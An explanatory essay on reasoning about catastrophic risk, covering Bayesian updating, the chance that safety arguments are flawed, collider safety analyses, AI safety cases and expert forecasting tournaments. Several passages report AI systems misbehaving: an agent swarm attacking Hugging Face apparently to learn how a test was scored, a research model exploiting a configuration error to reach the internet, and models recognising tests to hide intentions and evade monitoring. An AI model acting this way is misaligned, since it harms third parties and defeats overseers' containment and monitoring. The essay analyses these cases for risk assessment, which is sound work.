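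Without an event tree to convert a near miss into a fraction of an accident, one can treat the near miss as evidence and multiply the odds of danger by the strength of that evidence. In a recent example from AI, OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said it had moved to contain them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how a test was scored.

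Suppose someone had put a 40% probability on the claim that developers can't reliably keep capable agents within their limits. They might think an incident of this kind was 60% likely by now if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. The incident then triples their odds from 2:3 to 2:1, which raises the probability to 67%. If they treat this claim as equivalent to Carlsmith's third step, which he also put at 40%, his product rises from 5.1% to 8.6%. Even certainty about that step would raise the product only to 12.8%, if the probabilities of the other steps don't change.

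Whether they should stay there is debatable. One can argue that an incident on this scale makes later failures more likely too. But the company noticed and acted, which can be read as mild evidence that people can correct such failures before they grow. The attack fell far short of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step, and it is very weak evidence about the fifth, in which humanity permanently loses power. Someone who moves from 5% to 50% because of the attack needs to explain which later steps it made so much more likely.

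People who had expected such an incident should change their minds less. Suppose someone puts the danger at 10% and is 90% sure that an incident like this one will happen within a year. They can't consistently plan to raise their estimate to 20% when it does. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold in a year, weighted by how likely each is, and 90% of 20% is already 18%. Their estimate can rise to at most 11.1%, and only if a year without an incident would convince them that there was no danger at all. If 20% still seems right to them after the incident, their original 10% was too low.

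## The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Any probability given for an untestable catastrophe comes from an argument that may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how much allowance people should make for mistakes that nobody has found.

### A report of one in a billion

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, and read P(X|A) as "the probability of X if A is true". Then:

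P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it were. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. They think the catastrophe would be unlikely even with a flawed argument, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The report's own figure of one in a billion adds almost nothing to this, so on these estimates the catastrophe is about a thousand times more likely than the report states. If it happened, the odds would be about 1,000:1 that the argument had been flawed.

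The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. When Bethe called the ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible", he was in effect setting P(X|A) to zero. P(X) can still be above zero, because the physics might be wrong.

Doubts this small make little difference to a high estimate. With the same two figures of 1 in 1,000, a reported risk of 10% becomes 9.99%. Such doubts also matter little when the stakes are low. A homeowner can ignore an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, but the same chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

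### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues sort the errors in an argument by whether they occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. An astronomer predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, starts with a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that matter, and then calculates the path. Ord and colleagues require a theory or model only to be accurate enough for the question, so Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for most asteroids even though it is wrong in its details.

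The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculation is correct. If these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has a 1.2% chance of failing, mostly because the model may be inadequate.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the age of the Earth. He worked out how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present state and got 20 to 40 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. But the example isn't clear-cut, because his model was also at fault. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin had assumed,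 so Kelvin could have come much closer with the physics he had.

Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times its expected force, as an example of a failed model. The designers understood the nuclear physics and knew that a mistake could kill people, but they neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

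NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced figures in imperial units, and NASA's software read them as metric. Each program worked as its programmers intended, and the error arose when one used the other's output.

Different errors need different checks. A second person repeating Kelvin's arithmetic would only have confirmed his answer. Running a program many times may not help if every run uses ordinary inputs. Programmers used a standard search routine in Java for nine years before anyone noticed that it failed on very large lists.

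### How often careful people make mistakes

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they looked at retractions of scientific papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and colleagues took this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws and called their own figure of 1 in 1,000 "rather optimistic".

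"Probing the Improbable" bases its estimate of calculation errors on hospitals, where staff wrote down the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. It assumes that risk analysts are better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, and guesses that they make one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. Other studies found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying, and in roughly 88% of the spreadsheets that auditors examined.

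None of these figures measures how often a physicist's safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones. Their retraction figures include some papers withdrawn for misconduct, though unintentional errors accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002.

A harder problem is that most errors don't change a report's conclusion. If "flawed" means containing any mistake, the chance of a flaw, P(not A), is high for a long report, but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X|not A), is very low because a wrongly rounded figure doesn't make a collider dangerous. P(X|not A) is higher if "flawed" means containing a mistake big enough to overturn the conclusion, but then the error rates for spreadsheets and published statistics are little help in estimating P(not A). Either definition works if used consistently, but a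 reader who combines P(not A) from the first with P(X|not A) from the second will exaggerate the risk.

### Thirty steps and a real flaw

Dar and colleagues used a supernova argument to put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is 1.5 million times Dar and colleagues' upper limit on the risk, and Ord and colleagues say it would "easily overshadow" the risk estimate.

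But 0.3% is the chance that the argument is wrong, and the experiment could still be safe if it is. If the chance of disaster given an error were below about 1 in 1.5 million, possible errors would add less than 2 in a billion to the risk. A physicist could believe the chance is that low, since a dangerous strangelet would need several unlikely properties whatever the supernova record shows. Her confidence would then depend on that theoretical judgement as well as on the supernovae. The calculation is a good reason not to accept 2 in a billion as the final estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 0.3%.

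RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety analysis, which had ignored observation selection effects. Ord and colleagues use this as proof that experts can miss a gap in an important safety argument. The case also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, since Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected upper bound on the risk was still tiny, and the supernova argument had never depended on the Earth's survival.

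### Three arguments about black holes

Another worry was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make microscopic black holes. This could happen if, as some theories propose, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted, but critics asked what would happen if it didn't. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano answered by supposing, one after another, that their own reassurances were false.

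The safety argument began with the reasons to expect black holes to evaporate. Parts of Hawking's original derivation are doubtful, but physicists have since reached the same result in other ways. More generally, in quantum mechanics an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles.

Giddings and Mangano next supposed that black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would then have been making them in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, but these might move so fast that they fly straight through the planet, while some made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Most black holes of either kind would start out with an electric charge, which would make them slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have survived, so charged black holes must be harmless. Only black holes that lose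 their charge but don't evaporate could be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano thought this nearly contradictory, because losing charge and evaporating follow from similar quantum principles.

Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that a stable, neutral black hole forms anyway. Its growth rate would depend on the distance beyond which gravity behaves in the familiar way. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to do significant damage in the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser than the Earth, well before they reached the ages of a billion years or more that astronomers observe. Every distance falls into at least one of these ranges. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth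 and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so any errors in those rates probably mean that their calculation overstates the danger.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. If the arguments from evaporation, charge and the stars each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that an assumption they all depend on is false, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000, and improving the separate parts can't bring it any lower.

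The evaporation and charge arguments both assume that quantum theory holds near a tiny black hole. Someone who doubts evaporation because the theory may break down there can't rely on it to predict what would happen to the black hole's charge. The Earth's survival would still be reassuring if the black hole kept its charge, but she would have less reason to think it would keep it. The charge argument therefore adds less reassurance than an unrelated argument with the same chance of failure. The argument from the stars is more independent, because it relies mainly on how gravity and matter behave at distances where physicists have tested them. Like the charge argument, it still assumes that cosmic rays make the same black holes as a collider.

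A second group that repeats a safety analysis can catch some errors the first group missed. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, carried out a similar analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They used an improved method to recalculate how many black holes the Earth would capture, and they considered ways of making black holes in space that earlier work had left out. They ruled out charged stable black holes at the new machine.

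Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but didn't publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Such a figure might follow from the physics if the physics is right, but it can't be a sensible overall probability. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw brought only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the result would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger.

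Ord and colleagues thought that even the combined safety arguments did not settle whether the LHC was safe. They allowed for a 1 in 10,000 chance that the arguments were seriously flawed and, for illustration, set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the arguments were flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

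Physicists could have estimated the chance that the LHC would destroy the Earth if its safety review was flawed. Disaster would still require the LHC to make black holes, and those black holes would have to be stable, lose their charge and move slowly enough to stay in the planet. If each of these four conditions had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be 0.01%. These figures are guesses, but people can argue about each of them separately. The LHC has been colliding protons at high energy since 2010, and nobody has found any sign of microscopic black holes.

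### Objections to the formula

Doubting an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion pushes the estimate up, because, as Ord and colleagues point out, almost any other figure is higher. They add that doubt has the opposite effect on very high estimates. People who are confident that a catastrophe will happen therefore also have to allow for errors in their arguments. For example, suppose an argument puts the risk at 99% but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then about 81%.

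Their reply needs more care when the report gives an upper limit on the risk, as Dar and colleagues did for RHIC, because adding an allowance for error to an upper limit doesn't turn it into an estimate.

Another objection is that the method would forbid almost everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and even a minute chance of that is a large expected loss. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but is less help with a new machine or organism for which somebody has described a possible but far-fetched mechanism, because then the risks no longer look equal. People still have to decide which mechanisms deserve an investigation.

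They also say that their method could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory were flawed. That is too strong, since a bad guess at P(X|not A) gives a wrong answer even if decision theory is sound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection in the debate over AI and dismisses it because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That may answer the objection for warnings about AI, but it doesn't settle what to do when the probability is tiny.

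The most damaging objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the LHC. The table shows how much the overall risk changes with this value when a report gives a risk of one in a billion and its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
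|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The overall figure varies by a factor of 100,000. Ord and colleagues reply that even crude estimates can change how people see a risk, and that anyone who uses a very low value should defend it. Their argument justifies distrusting the one-in-a-billion estimate, but not replacing it with one in a million.

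To improve the guess, one can ask what the risk would have seemed without the report, and then what kind of error could have hidden a disaster. LA-602 used a cautiously high figure for nitrogen fusion, so correcting it only made the bomb look safer. Such assumptions protect against a wrong input and lower P(X|not A), but they give little protection against a process nobody thought of, such as the "less simple" mode of burning that LA-602 left open.

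Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example would be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. Even with that much doubt about their argument, the estimate is still 100 times the report's figure.

Weighting each risk estimate by its chance of being right is correct, but it makes alarming estimates hard to dismiss, because one large figure can outweigh many small ones even when it is unlikely to be right. If someone claims that the risk is 1 in 1,000, and readers give that claim a 1% chance of being right, it alone raises the overall estimate to about 1 in 100,000. Readers therefore need a good reason for choosing 1%, just as they need one for accepting a probability of 1 in a billion.

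### Safety cases for training AI

The formula also applies when the argument concerns an AI system. Companies in several safety-critical industries have to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 28, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and a later escape attempt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as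 for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

Suppose a safety case concludes that a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the case has a 5% chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000. Better evidence for the one-in-a-million figure would hardly change this. To lower the risk, the developer would have to make the case less likely to be flawed or limit the harm that a flaw could lead to.

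Recent events make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look too low for arguments that rely on containment. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, and that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later described further weaknesses in the company's internal systems and had not verified its fixes. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing how many runs went well. None of these failures came close to a global catastrophe, which is some evidence that P(X|not A) is not high for systems of this kind, but weaker evidence about more capable ones.

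Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in a safety case directly. They took a small part of an argument that an AI system can't give much help to cyber attackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future, and expected the problem to be worse for a complete safety case.

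Even 95% confidence that the argument is sound would be too low when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If a disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the 5% chance of a flaw would make the overall risk at least 1 in 20,000. The chance of a flaw would have to fall to 1 in 1,000 to reduce that part of the risk to one in a million, which requires about 99.986% confidence in each of the seven components.

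There is no agreed way to obtain such numbers. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that share a blind spot will make the same mistake. *Safe AI* (2022) warns that several mathematical methods for combining confidence in an argument can give implausible results. It describes an alternative in which assessors list the reasons for doubt and try to remove them one at a time. Barrett and colleagues also found that looking for doubts improved a safety case even when the final number was hard to believe. A list of the remaining doubts may be more useful than a figure of 95% to whoever approves a training run, as long as nobody treats the list as complete.

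The calculation with seven components assumes that the conclusion fails if any one component fails. A developer can do better with several safeguards, any one of which would be enough. OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment (training the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. If each failed independently one time in 10, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can tell when it is being tested and hides its intentions. It might then pass the alignment tests and also evade monitoring, leaving only containment. The chance that all three fail would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

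OpenAI is aware of this danger. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the company's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise that reasoning. Each measure protects the evidence for other safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but didn't think following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted developers to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would help them find out how often the safety case depended on its last working safeguard.

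Ord and colleagues' main remedy for errors is to have other people reproduce the work. They also suggest dividing the assessors into opposing teams, since people who want a particular answer tend to find it. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents. In November 2026 the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors and said their work would complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz called the assessors credible but thought they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

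One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If the fourth claim turns out to be false, confidence in the second and third should also fall, because finding no subversion in tests or daily use means much less if a model can plan it undetected.

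## Expert forecasts and how far they can be checked

Risk trees and safety cases need many probabilities that nobody has measured, and analysts usually get them by asking experts. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against an extinction, because nobody would be left to check them. Researchers have therefore tested the same people on questions that will have answers within a few years. They have also brought together those who disagree most to see whether either side can persuade the other.

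### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had predicted events a year or two ahead with unusual accuracy. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would help everyone converge on good predictions.

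The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams with the same type of participant, joined mixed teams, and finally reviewed another team's forecasts and arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored in time to pay the winners, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed this kind of scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* because forecasters get so little feedback on the accuracy of their long-range forecasts.

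Organisers can pay a forecaster for guessing the median answer of a separate group of careful people. Unless she can find out their answers some other way, her best strategy is to think carefully about the question herself. In a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the trial in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they doubt that the method works for extinction, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. In a repeat of the tournament, forecasters could also start from the medians of the first one and barely change them.

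The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the third from 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Here, "catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
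| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a difference of about a factor of eight in odds. Three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would move someone from the lower figure to the higher. The AI experts differed much more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median.

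Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Some of the participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had worked in teams of about a dozen people, most of them with anonymous usernames, and one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation. People may look harder for confirming evidence when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts could also reflect a sincere belief that AI will become very dangerous only after it passes some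 threshold. Someone who believes that would make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. But that belief doesn't explain why they overestimated the other participants' worry.

### Pessimists about everything

Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, even though these dangers have little to do with one another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues from this that the experts are probably too pessimistic. People who are pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to study them and become experts. People who are too optimistic about catastrophes have no similar reason to take up forecasting, and superforecasters who are too optimistic about everything find out when their forecasts fail. The experts may know of dangers that the superforecasters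 missed, but the two groups had months to exchange arguments before giving their final estimates.

The makeup of the expert group supports this suspicion. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

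But someone who is pessimistic about many risks may have a sound reason rather than a bias. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that people may differ over how fragile the world is, or over how well governments respond to danger. Anyone who thinks governments respond badly should expect more harm from AI, nuclear weapons and disease alike. And superforecasters get their feedback from events in the next year or two. They may correctly learn from it that dramatic predictions usually fail, but still be unprepared for an exception.

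The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't show that the lower probabilities are more accurate. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with typical views can predict the typical answer without any special insight.

### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members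 of the public.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so a formula that never predicts a surprise did well. Such a test provides little evidence about who would recognise that something unprecedented was approaching.

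AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests, and to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
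| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Language models improved faster than either group expected, and this largely explains all four results. Together, the results are therefore probably only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone, and multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps two to four. If the results were independent, the factor would be about 65.

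The experts may have come closer than the superforecasters on AI because they were generally readier to expect rapid change, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected more progress in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

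The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk or the experts' higher ones. One group's long-range estimates may still be more credible than the other's, because the participants' skill varied so little, and the questions were so unlike extinction, that the comparison was very unlikely to favour either side.

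More questions will have answers in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI advances, but it would not settle whether such a system would kill anyone.

### Eight weeks of argument

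In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, and later published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

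The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The organisers then asked whether the groups expected different things to happen soon. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups said they would worry more if this happened, and the worried group said it would worry somewhat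 less if it didn't. Yet averaged over its possible answers, one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 points.

The expected change is so small because the sceptics thought the METR finding was very unlikely. Karger says that they gave it about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it came. If 2030 arrived without the finding, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. A question can therefore be a poor crux on average even if one possible answer would change the estimate a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was a real demonstration of the kind the sceptics had asked for, but it doesn't by itself establish all the abilities that the question listed.

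The groups disagreed more about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being.

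If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. The difference arises partly because the 30% covers a wider range of outcomes, and partly because they think the danger is mostly centuries away. Anyone who quotes only the 0.12% as a sign that AI is safe leaves out the sceptics' 30% forecast for the longer period.

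The remaining disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results replied that this difference might come from the predictions themselves rather than from temperament, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can cite the historical record. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future still usually turn out wrong, even when there is a good reason for their length.

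### Feelings dressed up as numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor call the 2022 tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but think governments should ignore its figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is induction, which insurers use to estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. A different choice of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are much poorer guides to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

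A forecaster who has a reliable model can instead use deduction. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a burglar on a particular night at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out which busts of Napoleon the man still has to search. Asteroid forecasts are also partly deductive, since physics relates an asteroid's size to the damage it does. But there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will react.

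Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without either basis, subjective probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found no quantitative models behind the tournament's figures for what powerful AI would do. One forecaster reasoned that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another suggested that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Thoughtful people also disagree about which danger is greater. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

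Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can show from evidence that 3% is a better estimate of the chance of extinction by AI than 0.38%, but not every number is equally arbitrary. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion would need a strong argument for such confidence, like the physicists' arguments about colliders, and would have to be almost certain that the argument was sound. Nobody has an argument like that about AI, so a forecaster can reasonably reject one in a billion even without a model.

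Their advice that governments insisting on a figure should trust superforecasters over experts also has less support now. They based it on earlier research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists, but in the 2025 check the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Could a track record expose exaggeration?

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still point to her past success. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad gold receives a penalty of 3.8 points, and the experts' 8.6% receives 2.5. But a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million will almost always receive a penalty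 of only 0.01 points, because the event almost never happens. Ordinary luck in her other forecasts makes so small a penalty hard to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who face events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same but never gives a number below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration by observation.

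The calculation assumes that the two forecasters predict different sets of events, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events that the exaggerator gets wrong, and most of the luck would cancel out. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggerator would score an average of 0.000025 points less per question, and this difference would vary by about 0.005 points from one question to the next. Detecting the average difference with 95% confidence would take about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if the organisers asked only about events with a chance below 1%.

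A bigger exaggeration is even easier to expose. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, probably none will happen, and by the rule of three her 1% will then look too high. So a tournament could test for exaggeration if it asked enough of the right questions. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions, which is harder but not unreasonable if the researchers use simulated events.

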